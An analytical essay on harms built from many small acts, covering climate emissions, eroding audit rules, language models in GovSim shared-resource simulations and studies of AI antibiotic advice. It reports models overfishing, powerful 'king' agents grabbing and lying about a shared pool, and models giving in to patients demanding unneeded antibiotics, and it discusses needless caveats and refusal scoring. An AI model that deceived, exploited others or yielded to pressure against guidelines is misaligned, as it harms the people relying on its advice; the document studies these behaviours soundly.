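The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied the no-difference argument to driving a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday for fun. According to *Inefficacy, inaction and individual responsibility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued that one drive is not enough to cause climate change, that climate change would happen without it, and that the driver does not intend it. He thought individuals should instead press for collective action through politics.

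However, an act can cause some of a harm without being enough to cause all of it. Oceans and plants take up part of every tonne of carbon dioxide, but nothing in the atmosphere cancels the effect of a single tonne as a shop's spare stock can cancel the effect of a single purchase. The useful figure is therefore the harm that one more tonne does.

John Nolt, another philosopher, estimated one person's harm as a share of the total. He treated an average American as responsible for one two-billionth of the suffering or death of two billion people over a thousand years, and concluded that one American's lifetime emissions cause the severe suffering or death of one or two people. A critic replied that a tiny share in two billion people's suffering is not equivalent to killing one person. Dividing a total equally can also misstate the difference one act makes. Kagan borrows an example from Parfit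 in which five people save 25 lives but four would have been enough. Each rescuer's share is five lives, but the fifth rescuer would have done more good by saving one person elsewhere.

Broome (2021) estimates in *How much harm does each of us do?* that an average American's emissions would take a total of six or seven years of life from other people if the global response to climate change were very weak. A moderately strong response would cut that loss to around six months. IFLScience's *The Carbon Emissions Of Three Americans Are Enough To Kill One Person* reports a separate estimate of one death over the next century for every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide added at 2020 emission rates. About 3.5 Americans emit that much in their lifetimes, or roughly 1,270 tonnes each.

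If Broome's figures refer to the same lifetime total, they imply a loss of between 3.5 and 45 hours of life per tonne. The estimate of deaths implies a loss of about 20 hours per tonne if each person who dies loses ten years of life. A long-haul flight can emit a tonne or more per passenger. The range is wide, mostly because so much depends on what governments do, but even the lowest figure is a significant loss.

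### Three shapes of accumulation

A harm is additive when each act does about the same damage however many other people act the same way. Emissions are roughly additive over small ranges, and so are the delays in Parfit's commuting example. Someone who drives instead of taking the bus saves a few minutes but might delay a thousand other people by two seconds each, or about 33 minutes in total. An adviser can calculate this without predicting what anyone else will do.

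A threshold harm depends on how close the total already is to a limit, so the same advice could be harmless one year and disastrous the next. A village might fish a lake safely for generations, then lose the whole stock after a few dozen people take one extra fish each. Researchers have also given language models this problem in simulations. An adviser can leave the subject out if they know the fish stock is healthy, but should raise it if they know the stock is close to collapse, even if the user wants only a few fish.

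A self-reinforcing harm grows because each act makes later acts more likely or more damaging. Resistant bacteria multiply and spread, which makes antibiotic resistance partly a harm of this kind. Exceptions to a rule can also reinforce themselves, because each one is a precedent for the next. If every exception leads to $m$ more on average, and each of those leads to $m$ more, then one exception produces in total

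$$1+m+m^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-m}$$

exceptions, including itself, as long as $m$ is below 1. The total is 2 if $m$ is 0.5 and 10 if $m$ is 0.9. If $m$ is 1 or more, the series has no limit. An estimate of only the direct damage could therefore be far too low. Early exceptions also do more harm than late ones, so an adviser who waits for a visible pattern may raise the problem too late.

Nefsky warns against exaggerating this kind of influence. Most people's grocery shopping doesn't inspire anyone else to change what they buy. If influence were the only reason to buy fair-trade coffee, a celebrity who bought it would mostly be persuading fans to do something pointless. An exception to an official rule has more predictable influence, because the office keeps it on file and the next applicant can cite it.

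### How exceptions weaken an institution

Suppose a county awards 1,000 contracts a year and its audit office checks 200 of them at random. A contractor could gain $5,000 by padding a bill but would lose $50,000 if an audit exposed it. Padding doesn't pay as long as the chance of an audit is above 10 percent. The office is short of staff, so an official asks a chatbot to draft a memo reducing the number of audits to 190. The next memo reduces it to 180. Each request has a good reason behind it. The contractor still has no incentive to cheat when the number reaches 110, but padding pays once it falls to 90.

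Nobody can point to a particular victim, because in a county of 100,000 people each padded bill costs each resident five cents. The number of cases found may even fall as fraud rises. If contractors pad 50 of the 1,000 bills, 200 audits will find about ten of them. If they pad 100 bills and the office conducts only 90 audits, it will find about nine. Fraud has doubled, but the county sees fewer cases and can cite the drop as a reason to reduce audits again. Real contractors differ in how much they stand to gain, so the damage would probably build up more gradually than in this example, which would make it even harder to notice.

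Checking whether each step is legal would not solve the problem. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) cites work by Bermeo, Varol and Scheppele on how democratic erosion often proceeds through lawful channels while weakening the real limits on those in power. In the paper's formal model, politicians design oversight, and the consequences appear only after a new leader inherits it and perhaps tries to undermine it. The official who asks for fewer audits may be honest, but the change can still cause harm, depending on who holds the job in ten years.

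But an adviser who treated every exception as the start of a collapse would be wrong most of the time. A school with a broken boiler in January shouldn't have to wait for three competing bids. Some oversight bodies duplicate each other's work, and some have rules that protect established firms more than the public. Whether a request is worrying depends mostly on how the exception works. A waiver does little to weaken a rule if it expires, leaves a record and needs approval from someone outside the department, but a permanent exemption that the department grants itself weakens the rule even if nobody abuses it at first.

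### A test of power grabs

No published test appears to measure whether models point out this kind of erosion when someone asks for help weakening an audit or an oversight body. The closest is *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), which gave 24 American and Chinese models requests from people who wanted to change who holds power. Models refused 3.1 percent of requests when the user would gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5 percent when someone else would lose power but the user wouldn't gain any, and 23.6 percent when the user would take power from another party. In that last group, refusals rose from 13.8 percent when the target was an individual to 41.3 percent when it was a whole society. The researchers detected no such trend in control requests that shifted nobody's power.

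This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that models do not treat a loss of power as less serious when it falls on many people. But it shows little about the audit memo. Every request in PowerBench makes clear that power would shift and leaves out how the user would bring that about. Requests that erode an institution usually name a small procedural step and give an innocent reason for it, without making clear that power would shift.

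The scoring would also give no credit to the most useful kind of reply, one that drafts the memo but warns that it would leave too few audits. Martorell and colleagues counted a response as a refusal only if nothing significant in it advanced the request, so this reply would get the same score as a memo drafted without comment. They also switched off the models' reasoning, which could have helped the models notice less obvious consequences.

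A better test would use the same memo in several settings. In one, the memo would be the first in years to reduce audits, and in another, an attached log would show ten earlier reductions. Like the test for mentions of future people, this one would include a control, such as a request to relax a dress code. A model that pointed out the falling number of audits only in the version with the log would be responding to the pattern.

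### When a small harm is worth mentioning

Mentioning a harm is worthwhile when

$$q\,(h-b)>c,$$

where $h$ is the harm to others that the user could avoid, $b$ is what the user would give up to avoid it, $q$ is the chance that the mention changes the user's decision, and $c$ is the cost of reading it. Take a ten-second warning about a flight that emits a tonne of carbon dioxide for each passenger. Suppose one reader in 1,000 decides not to fly and loses little by staying at home. At 3.5 to 45 hours of life per tonne, the warning saves between 12 seconds and nearly three minutes of life on average, so it is worth its ten seconds even at the low end, though only just. The same warning about a five-kilometre drive, which emits about a kilogram, saves less than a fifth of a second. That warning is noise.

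Even when the harm is large, a warning can also be noise. If the user already knows about the harm or has no realistic alternative, $q$ is close to zero. A general remark that flying is bad for the climate will change few decisions. Mentioning that a train covers the same route in four hours may help more, because the user may not know about it.

Needless text in AI replies is itself a harm made of many small contributions. A useless caveat that takes ten seconds to read wastes about 2,800 hours of people's time if a chatbot adds it to a million replies, and people may also learn to skip the caveats that matter.

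The number of users also gives developers a reason to act that individual users lack. One shopper has almost no chance of getting past a buffer of 8 million chickens. A chatbot that persuaded five million people to cook lentils instead of chicken twice a month would get past it, so Budolfson's objection does not apply to the developer who chooses the chatbot's default recipes. Martorell and colleagues argue similarly that a bias too small to matter in one conversation could shift power across millions. But the chatbot shouldn't tell each cook that one dinner will cause another chicken to suffer, because that is probably false. It could suggest the lentils without claiming anything about the effect of a single meal.

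Some users also decide for many people at once. A household that asks for a chicken recipe is far below any tipping point, but a caterer planning meals for 200 schools may not be. An AI may need only a sentence to address one farm's extra pumping, but it should fully calculate the effects when asked to write pumping rules for a whole district.

A chatbot that receives only the request for the audit memo cannot tell whether this is the first reduction in auditing or the eleventh. It can ask how many contracts would still face an audit, and suggest an end date and a reviewer from outside the department. It can do this in two sentences without accusing anyone. For a one-off waiver to replace the school's boiler, noting when the waiver expires is probably enough.

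## Language models managing a shared resource

A common-pool resource is a shared stock, such as a village's fishing lake, that anyone can draw on and that overuse can destroy. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) puts language models in charge of such resources in a simulation called GovSim. The simulation tests how a model deals with the results of its own earlier choices, which a single question about money or policy cannot do.

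### Twelve months on a lake

Five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately chooses how much to catch.
2. The simulation carries out all the choices at once and reveals who caught what.
3. The agents talk freely.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons, and a run succeeds if the fishery lasts twelve months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds share 100 hectares of pasture, and each sheep eats a hectare a month. In the other, factory owners share a river, and each pallet of goods they make pollutes 1 percent of the water.

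The sustainable threshold is the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's. For a stock $h(t)$ that grows by a factor $g$, it is

$$f(t)=\max\{x : g\,(h(t)-x)\ge h(t)\}.$$

Since the fish double each month, $g$ is 2 and the threshold is half the stock. From a full lake of 100 tons, the agents can take 50 tons, or 10 each, and the remaining 50 double back to 100, so they can repeat this catch indefinitely. If they take 70 tons, the remaining 30 grow only to 60. If they keep taking 70 percent of the stock, it shrinks by 40 percent a month and falls below 5 tons in about half a year. The lake can still recover from a single catch of 70 tons if the agents take only 10 tons in total the next month, because the 50 tons left then double to 100.

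### The 2024 results and a reproduction

Most models available in 2024 failed to sustain the shared resource for the full year, and eight of the 13 in the main results never did. GPT-4o did best, lasting the year in 53.3 percent of its 15 runs, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 46.7 percent and GPT-4-turbo at 40 percent. When Piatti and colleagues stopped the more successful models from talking to each other, overuse rose by about 22 percent. Adding a newcomer told to care only about its own profit cut GPT-4o's survival rate to 33.3 percent.

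The researchers also tried a prompt based on universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Runs lasted four months longer on average.

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for the full year in every run. With the other models, it collapsed within about two months, typically after they took more than 70 percent of the lake's fish in the first harvest, before they could talk. With the universalisation prompt, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models also kept the fishery going for the year, but it still collapsed in the first month with two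 Llama 2 models.

The prompt also gave the agents the sustainable amount, so the moral idea may not explain all of this improvement. Two results suggest that the number accounted for much of it. Without the prompt, GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each, an equal fifth of the whole lake. With it, they took exactly 10. They may have been trying to share fairly all along, but divided the stock instead of its growth. GPT-4o agents were already fishing sustainably without the prompt, and each caught about 71 tons over the year out of a possible 120. With the prompt, each caught 116 tons. Knowing the safe limit could lead a cautious agent to catch more fish, while an appeal to restraint is unlikely to. A better experiment would give some agents only the number and others only the question "What if everybody did that?"

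*Kant-Q* (2026) applies the moral idea on its own to simple learning agents that are not language models. The algorithm learns one action for all agents, and each agent then catches the full 120 tons. This works partly because no agent can take more than its neighbours, which GovSim's agents are tempted to do.

Talking to more restrained agents can also help if it happens in time. When Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month but cut its catch after the others objected, and every run lasted the year. With three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents, every run ended in the first month.

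Even a sensible agreement can fail if nobody updates it. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each and one takes 20. The stock recovers only to 80 tons, so the safe catch is 8 tons each. In one conversation after such a harvest, a DeepSeek-V3 agent suggested a limit of 10 tons, the safe limit for a full lake. If all five agents kept to 10 tons, the stock would fall to 60 tons, then to 20, and they would empty the lake in the fourth month. The DeepSeek-V3 agents avoided this by cutting their catches further when necessary.

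### Power and hostility

Real users of a shared resource are rarely equals. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four agents a pool of $120 that doubles after each round. The agents cannot talk, and they earn money from what they take and from what they leave in the pool. In the unequal versions, one agent moves last and sees what the others took. This agent is either a "boss", who can take up to $30, or a "king", who can take everything that remains. In the harshest version, the king also announces the size of the pool and may lie about it.

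| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The survival rate is the share of five runs that lasted all twelve rounds. Across the eleven models that Borah tested, it was 34.5 percent lower with a boss than with equal agents, 72.7 percent lower with a king and 87.3 percent lower with a king who could lie. A model that looks after a resource among equals may therefore destroy it when one agent has more power.

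Borah borrowed the design from a laboratory experiment in which 19 human kings took an average of $18.16. In the first round, GPT-4o kings took $17.40, but GPT-4o-mini kings took $72.60. The human kings played only once, so they had less reason than the models to save anything for later.

Hostility can have a similar effect. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, added a passage to GovSim's instructions that described how each pair of agents felt about each other, from −1 for hostility to 1 for affection. In groups of three GPT-4.1 agents, changing every relationship from −1 to 1 raised a combined sustainability score by about 81 points out of 100. The researchers also described relationships in terms of trust and influence, and across four models, the positive version did clearly better in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

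Instructions describing friendly relationships did not reliably lead to higher scores than instructions that left relationships out. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same either way. The 81-point gap may therefore show how well GPT-4.1 acts out hostility when told to, more than how much its cooperation depends on friendly relationships.

### Newer models and human players

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) reports a GovSim-style test of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 122B, which are among the newest in published tests of this kind. It uses a stricter rule, in which each agent needs seven units of fish per round and drops out for good if its catch and savings cannot cover that. A full lake can provide 50 units a round, and five agents need 35. Even so, only 72.5 percent of the 40 runs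 reached the twelfth round, and 52.5 percent did so without any agent starving.

In another version, the lake's capacity shrank over time, so the agents had to save early surpluses for later. Only 5 percent of these runs kept everyone fed, although one careless harvest could ruin a run. Several of the eight models were small, and no published study appears to have run GovSim on the leading models of late 2026.

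People did better than models in a different game. Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, had groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents pick apples from six trees. A tree died if someone picked its last apple. A program that always overharvested played alongside each group, and random shocks removed more apples. The GPT-4 groups ran out of apples in fewer than 250 steps, while the human groups usually finished with some left. Only people played a harsher version with slower regrowth and 1,000 steps, and about 60 percent of their trees survived. The researchers think people spared the last apples on a tree, whereas the GPT-4 agents tended to pick them.

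This is weak evidence about newer models. GPT-4 was already poor at GovSim, lasting the full year in only one of 15 runs. GPT-4 also played the apple game from a written summary of its surroundings, while the people saw the trees on a screen, so some of the gap may come from poor perception.

### Bad arithmetic, distrust or neglect of the future

A model might take all the fish in a lake because of temporal myopia, meaning that it gives next month too little weight. It might instead have misjudged how fast the fish population regrows, or expected others to take whatever it left.

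In 2024, bad arithmetic was a plausible explanation for why models overharvested. Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a harvest without group discussion, and even the best model chose a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time. Models that did better on these questions also made the resource last longer, although more capable models tend to do better at both for many reasons.

It explains less of what newer tests found. Borah gave six models separate arithmetic questions, and they were almost perfect at calculating the next round's pool. GPT-4o-mini also chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions about how much to take. But when it played the game as king, it took 96 percent of what the others had left, and every run collapsed after one round.

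Results from a version of GovSim in which housemates have to remove rubbish before it makes their home unlivable also cast doubt on the arithmetic explanation. Curvo and colleagues designed this version to be mathematically equivalent to the fishery, yet eight of 11 models succeeded in every run, while only three of the 11 did so with fish. The researchers suggest that the models try harder to avoid losses than to make gains. A simpler possibility is that picking too large a number empties the lake but only leaves the house very clean.

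Distrust explains some of the results better than bad arithmetic or a general neglect of the future. When GPT-5 agents worked under a boss, they first took more than their sustainable share in round 12, when there was nothing left to save for. Under a king, they did so in round 2 on average. The regrowth rule and the number of rounds were the same in both cases, so the other two explanations cannot account for the difference. A subordinate who leaves money behind may lose it to the king. Some of the GPT-5 agents argued in their written reasoning that cooperation was futile when nobody could restrain the king.

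In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) also blame distrust for some collapses. When they ran GovSim on a Qwen model without conversation, an agent that expected the others to fish heavily could treat this as a reason to fish first. But agents told to predict one another still kept the resource going for 32.2 percent of the available time on average, compared with 26.5 percent for agents that reasoned without this step. A method that had each agent work out a fair division of the task reached 85.2 percent. Without one part of that method, the agents divided up the whole stock instead of its growth, which may be the same mistake that GPT-4o-mini made with its 20 tons.

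Ordinary impatience is a poor explanation for fishing a lake until it is empty. When the fish population has room to grow, a ton left in the lake today becomes two tons next month. A sole owner would take that ton now only if they valued a ton next month at less than half a ton today. Even at a discount rate of 200 percent a year, which is within the range Goli and Singh estimated for early GPT models, catching 50 tons a month for a year is worth about 380 tons today, compared with 100 tons from emptying the lake at once.

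But if five agents share the two tons equally, the agent that left one ton gets back only 0.4 tons. A perfectly patient agent that cares about its own catch will therefore hold back only if it expects this to make the others hold back too. This means a group can ruin its fishery even if every member thinks carefully about next year.

Some agents did look ahead. GPT-4o kings usually took little until the final round and then took a large share, which was selfish but not short-sighted.

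The best evidence that delay itself can change a model's choice comes from voting in Rehm's experiment, where agents could pass laws, including laws that expelled a member. The share of votes in favour was 8.3 percent when the law would expel a named agent immediately, 32.6 percent when it would expel a named agent in a later round, and 54.7 percent when the later expulsion named no one. Both delay and anonymity seem to have made the harm easier to accept. However, a voter might reasonably hope that the group would repeal the law before it expelled anyone.

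To tell the explanations apart, a researcher could change one condition at a time. The model would first manage the lake alone, which rules out distrust. Then, still alone, it would get a table showing next month's stock for every possible catch, so it doesn't have to do the arithmetic. Next, it would share the lake with four simple programs, after being told that each will always take 10 tons, and finally with four unknown partners.

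| Reason for overfishing | Alone | Alone, with table | Four predictable partners, with table | Four unknown partners, with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudges regrowth | Overfishes | Sustainable | Sustainable | Sustainable |
| Distrusts others | Sustainable | Sustainable | Sustainable | Overfishes |
| Neglects the future | Overfishes | Overfishes | Overfishes | Overfishes |

The predictable partners also help distinguish selfishness from neglect of the future. Because their catch never changes, an extra ton that the model takes from a full lake this month reduces its own catch next month by two tons. Even a selfish agent should hold back if it takes future catches into account. In some runs, the researcher could announce that someone will drain the lake after this month's catch. A model that still left half the fish would be following a habit of restraint rather than responding to future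 consequences.

### From playing a fisherman to advising one

GovSim is most like real advice in that all five agents run on one model. If five fishermen separately ask the same chatbot for a fair catch and it tells each of them 20 tons, they will empty the lake, as five GPT-4o-mini agents did. Like *Kant-Q*, the chatbot's developer chooses one policy that many will follow.

In other ways, playing the game is easier than giving advice. GovSim's instructions explain how the fish stock regrows, and the agents learn its size and everyone's catch each month. A fisherman who asks a chatbot how to cover a boat loan may mention none of this. The harm in the game also falls on the same agents within weeks. A model that sustains the stock for a year has shown that it can protect its own future catch, but not that it would warn a Kansas farmer about people who will need the aquifer in 2060.

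A player also has a reason to overfish that an adviser lacks, because only the player keeps the fish. A model that takes everything when playing a king might give a real fisherman careful advice. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4's attitude to losses differed between giving advice and playing a character, so researchers shouldn't assume that behaviour carries over in either direction. Dramatic role names are probably not the main problem, since the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed when Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels.

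A closer test would keep the lake but make the model an adviser. Five simulated fishermen would each describe their debts and recent catches in a separate conversation and ask how much to fish this month, without mentioning the fish stock. The researcher would record whether each reply mentioned the state of the lake, then run the simulation as if all five had followed the advice. In a second version, the researcher would tell the model that it was advising the whole village. If the model then recommended smaller catches, it had probably answered each fisherman in the first version as if nobody else were asking.

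## Antibiotic advice and drug resistance

A course of antibiotics can cure a patient this week and leave the drug slightly less effective for other people for years. Antibiotics are therefore a shared resource, and doctors already give advice about using them every day. Giacobbe, Marelli and colleagues describe prescribing as a balance between the best treatment for the patient and the need to limit resistance in *Advantages and limitations of large language models for antibiotic prescribing*. Prescribing guidelines already contain a judgment about that balance, so researchers can check a model's advice against a written standard and against what doctors prescribed for the same patients.

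### How antibiotic use spreads resistance

A few bacteria in any large population may carry a gene that lets them survive a particular drug. The drug kills their competitors, so the survivors multiply, and they can pass the gene to other bacteria. This also happens among the harmless bacteria in a patient's gut, so even a pointless course for a cold can add to resistance. One course adds little, but the bacteria it favours can keep spreading. *Social learning of prescribing behavior can promote population optimum of antibiotic use* (2018) lists prescribing habits among the causes of resistance and notes that bacteria have been developing resistance to new drugs faster and faster.

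Broad-spectrum antibiotics kill many kinds of bacteria, so they favour resistance in many kinds at once. Doctors also need them when an infection resists the usual drugs. The World Health Organization sorts antibiotics into groups called Access, Watch and Reserve, and encourages doctors to avoid needless use of the last two.

Resistant bacteria directly caused about 1.27 million deaths in 2019 and contributed to about 4.95 million, according to estimates cited in *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026). A recent forecast puts direct deaths at about 1.91 million in 2050. The better-known figure of 10 million a year is a worst case. *Recent advancements in artificial intelligence applications for the mitigation of antimicrobial resistance* (Valavarasu, Marathe and colleagues, 2026) adds that the burden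 is heaviest in poorer countries, where doctors often have to prescribe without laboratory tests.

An adviser can sometimes follow a guideline without concern for the people whom resistance would harm. If the infection is viral, an antibiotic offers the patient no benefit and risks side effects, so an adviser who cared only about the patient would refuse it too. The patient's interest conflicts with everyone else's mainly when an antibiotic might help a little, or when a broad-spectrum drug is slightly more likely to work than a narrow-spectrum one.

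### Doctors and a model in Bucharest

Hospital doctors often face that choice because they usually have to start treatment before a laboratory has identified the bacteria. Antonie and colleagues studied 493 admissions to the internal medicine department of a Bucharest emergency hospital between 2020 and 2024. The median patient was 72 years old, and 63 percent had caught pneumonia outside hospital. In February 2026, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a structured summary of each patient's first 24 hours, along with data on local bacteria and resistance, and asked it to choose the first antibiotics.

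They then applied a set of stewardship rules, which are meant to keep antibiotics effective. The rules covered three types of broad-spectrum treatment: carbapenems, drugs against *Pseudomonas* bacteria, and drugs against MRSA, a resistant form of *Staphylococcus*. A prescription broke the rules if it included one of these and the patient's record showed no accepted reason for it, such as septic shock or a previous resistant infection.

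| Outcome | Doctors | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose at least one of the broad-spectrum types | 58.6% | 39.6% |
| Broke the stewardship rules | 17.0% | 4.9% |
| Chose a drug active against the bacterium later found (158 patients) | 61% | 70% |

The last row matters because a model could easily follow the rules by undertreating people. In the 158 cases where a laboratory identified a bacterium and tested drugs on it, GPT-5.2 chose narrower drugs on the whole and still covered the bacterium slightly more often. But these cases were only a third of the total, and doctors may have sent more samples from sicker patients.

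The comparison favoured the model in some ways. Its summary included the kinds of recorded risk factors that the rules used, whereas a doctor might have reacted to how ill a patient looked, which nobody wrote down. Some of the information may also have been added to the record after the doctor prescribed.

The study also provides little evidence about whether the model would recommend antibiotics for too many people. Antonie and colleagues excluded 262 screened patients who had received no antibiotics in their first 24 hours, so they didn't test whether GPT-5.2 would recommend antibiotics for patients whom doctors had left untreated. It recommended no antibiotic for five of the 493 patients who had received one. None of the five met the rules' criteria for severe illness or a high risk of resistance, but that doesn't show that they would have been safe without treatment.

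GPT-5.2 may simply have repeated what guidelines usually recommend, without weighing resistance. That would make no difference to people who will need carbapenems in ten years, as long as the guidelines are good and cover the case, but it would matter in an unusual case, where the model has no guideline to repeat.

Narrower antibiotic treatment need not be worse for the patient. *Can we rely on artificial intelligence to guide antimicrobial therapy?* (AlGain, Marra and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials of computer prompts that appeared when doctors ordered antibiotics for adults who were not critically ill. The prompts, which did not come from language models, cut days of extended-spectrum treatment by 28.4 percent for pneumonia and 17.4 percent for urinary infections, with no significant difference in safety.

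### When no antibiotic is needed

General practitioners (GPs) write most antibiotic prescriptions, and they often have to decide whether to prescribe. In *GP or ChatGPT?*, Nguyen, Amin and colleagues (2025) gave 24 short case descriptions to six models and to one GP each from Ireland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Norway. Guidelines recommended an antibiotic in 12 of the cases, so always prescribing would have been right half the time. Judged by American guidelines, the models decided correctly whether to prescribe in 88 to 100 percent of cases, and ChatGPT, Copilot, Mistral and Claude were right in every case. The GPs were right in 83 to 92 percent, judged by their own countries' guidelines.

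With so few cases, the gap between GPs and models reflects only a few decisions. Each GP made two to four mistakes, and each model made zero to three. The scores also combine unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions with failures to prescribe needed ones. Still, four models had perfect scores, which is good evidence against a general tendency to overprescribe, even among models from 2024.

The models did worse at adjusting their advice to each country's guidelines, which matters here because countries base those guidelines on local resistance data. Claude's choice of drug matched the guidelines every time for the United States, Ireland and the United Kingdom, but only half the time for Norway. ChatGPT's matched every time for the United States and 58 percent of the time for Norway. No model cited the correct Norwegian guideline in more than 13 percent of cases. Most likely, the models lacked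 information about the Norwegian guidelines, rather than giving less weight to resistance in Norway.

A developer can fix that kind of ignorance by having the model look up the local guideline before it answers. EMJ's *AI Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Clinical Promise* describes one such system, whose developers concluded that local guidelines significantly improved the advice, but not enough for use with patients.

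Doctors are also an uneven standard for judging AI advice. In a study reported in Michigan Medicine's *Hospital-affiliated doctors prescribe fewer antibiotics through telehealth than third-party physicians*, outside contract doctors prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections nearly twice as often as the hospital system's own emergency doctors. A model that recommended antibiotics at a rate halfway between the two would look careless or restrained depending on which group it was compared with.

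### Older models and a wider range of results

Other studies are less favourable. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies published between 2023 and 2025. In the studies of antibiotic treatment, models agreed with specialists about half the time. In one comparison, 14 models chose the right antibiotic in between 30 and 100 percent of cases. In two studies of bloodstream infections and blood cultures, 13 and 16 percent of the models' recommendations were harmful or inadequate, compared with 1 to 4 percent for experts.

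Much of that harm came from mistakes other than overprescribing, such as drugs that did not work against the bacterium, failures to deal with the source of an infection, and omitted heart scans. A model's disagreement with a specialist is evidence that it neglected resistance only if it chose the broader drug. Gorenshtein and colleagues rated only seven of the 31 studies as having a low risk of bias, and about two-thirds of the 31 used invented or simplified cases.

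Early models sometimes prescribed far too much. In *Addressing Overprescribing Challenges*, Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose medicines of all kinds for intensive-care patients. A 2023 version of GPT-4 listed about 86 per patient, while doctors had prescribed about 23. Llama 2 and Llama 3 listed about 150, nearly every medicine on offer, and ChatGLM listed almost none.

These numbers look more like a failure to understand the task than a view about future patients. Zhao and colleagues trained an open model on real prescriptions, and it then listed about 24 medicines per patient. AlGain and colleagues also mention frequent overtreatment in one study of GPT-4, but their review covers only six studies of language models, all from before November 2024.

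### Patients who insist

A model given the correct guideline may still give in to pressure from a patient. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models play an emergency doctor while another model played a patient who kept asking for unnecessary treatment. One patient wanted antibiotics after eight days of sinus trouble that was probably viral. The doctor's instructions included the relevant guideline, but over ten exchanges the models still gave in to this patient in 37.9 percent of encounters.

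The models varied widely around this average. Across this and two other scenarios, two models never gave in and one always did. The models dated from October 2025 or earlier, and newer or larger ones were not consistently firmer.

The other two patients wanted opioids for back pain and a CT scan for a headache. Models gave in to 27.2 percent of the opioid requests and 44.0 percent of the scan requests. Temporal myopia would predict that order, since the dangers of opioids are more immediate and obvious than those of an unnecessary scan or antibiotic. But three scenarios are too few to establish a pattern, and developers may have trained models to be especially careful about opioids. The sinus patient was also only two days short of when the guideline allows antibiotics, so some models may have given in as a precaution.

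*Clinical Safety of AI-Generated Antibiotic Prescribing Advice* describes a test of five models on 1,000 simulated viral infections. The researchers first asked an ordinary medical question and, if the model refused antibiotics, followed it with misinformation from the patient. The models recommended antibiotics in 6.6 percent of cases after the first question and in another 17.3 percent after the misinformation, so nearly three-quarters of the bad recommendations came after the misinformation. The models often chose broad-spectrum drugs. However, because every infection was viral, a model that always refused antibiotics would have scored perfectly.

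### Three reasons for the same prescription

Even without a demanding patient, a needless antibiotic can have several causes. Suppose an adviser recommends the drug when

$$p\,b-s>w\,R.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the infection is bacterial, $b$ is how much the drug helps if it is, and $s$ is the harm from side effects. $R$ is the expected harm to other people from resistance, and $w$ is the weight the adviser gives that harm, after any discount for delay.

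Take a patient with a 10 percent chance of a bacterial infection. The drug would save two days of illness if the infection is bacterial, and its side effects cost the equivalent of 0.1 days. The added resistance costs other people 0.3 days. (These numbers are invented.) The patient gains 0.1 days on average, so an adviser who counts other people equally should refuse. An adviser could still recommend the drug for any of these reasons:

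- It misjudges the diagnosis and puts the chance of a bacterial infection at 30 percent.
- It is very cautious and assumes that leaving a bacterial infection untreated would cost six days of illness instead of two.
- It neglects resistance and sets $w$ at zero.

Only the last of these is temporal myopia, and caution is sometimes right. Antonie and colleagues cite studies that link the wrong initial antibiotic to higher death rates in serious infections such as sepsis. For a patient with sepsis, $b$ is very large, and an adviser who held back a broad-spectrum drug to protect future patients could kill that patient.

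To test whether a model neglects resistance, a researcher has to hold the patient's benefit fixed and vary only $R$, the harm from resistance. The case could describe a bladder infection and two drugs with the same cure rate, side effects, price and length of treatment. Every 1,000 courses of drug A would lead to one resistant infection in other people, while the same number of courses of drug B would lead to one, ten or 100, depending on the version of the case. A model that gives resistance any weight should choose A whenever B would lead to more resistant infections.

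The case also has to include a laboratory result showing that both drugs work against this patient's bacteria. Otherwise, the model might avoid B only because it takes B's higher number to mean that B is less likely to cure the patient.

Giving B a small advantage would show how much weight the model gives to other people. Suppose B ends the illness half a day sooner, and each resistant infection causes someone ten days of illness. Over 1,000 courses, B saves its patients 500 days, so an impartial adviser would switch to A once B caused more than 50 extra resistant infections. A model that switched only at 500 would be giving other people a tenth of the weight it gives the patient. If the switching point rose when those infections were moved from next year to twenty years from now, the model would also be discounting for delay.

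Two more versions would identify the other causes. If the model chooses well with the laboratory result but prescribes needlessly without it, the problem is diagnosis. If it chooses A when both drugs are certain to work, but switches to B when A has a 1 percent chance of failing, the cause is caution. The researcher should also include patients who clearly need a broad-spectrum drug, to catch models that always choose the narrow one.

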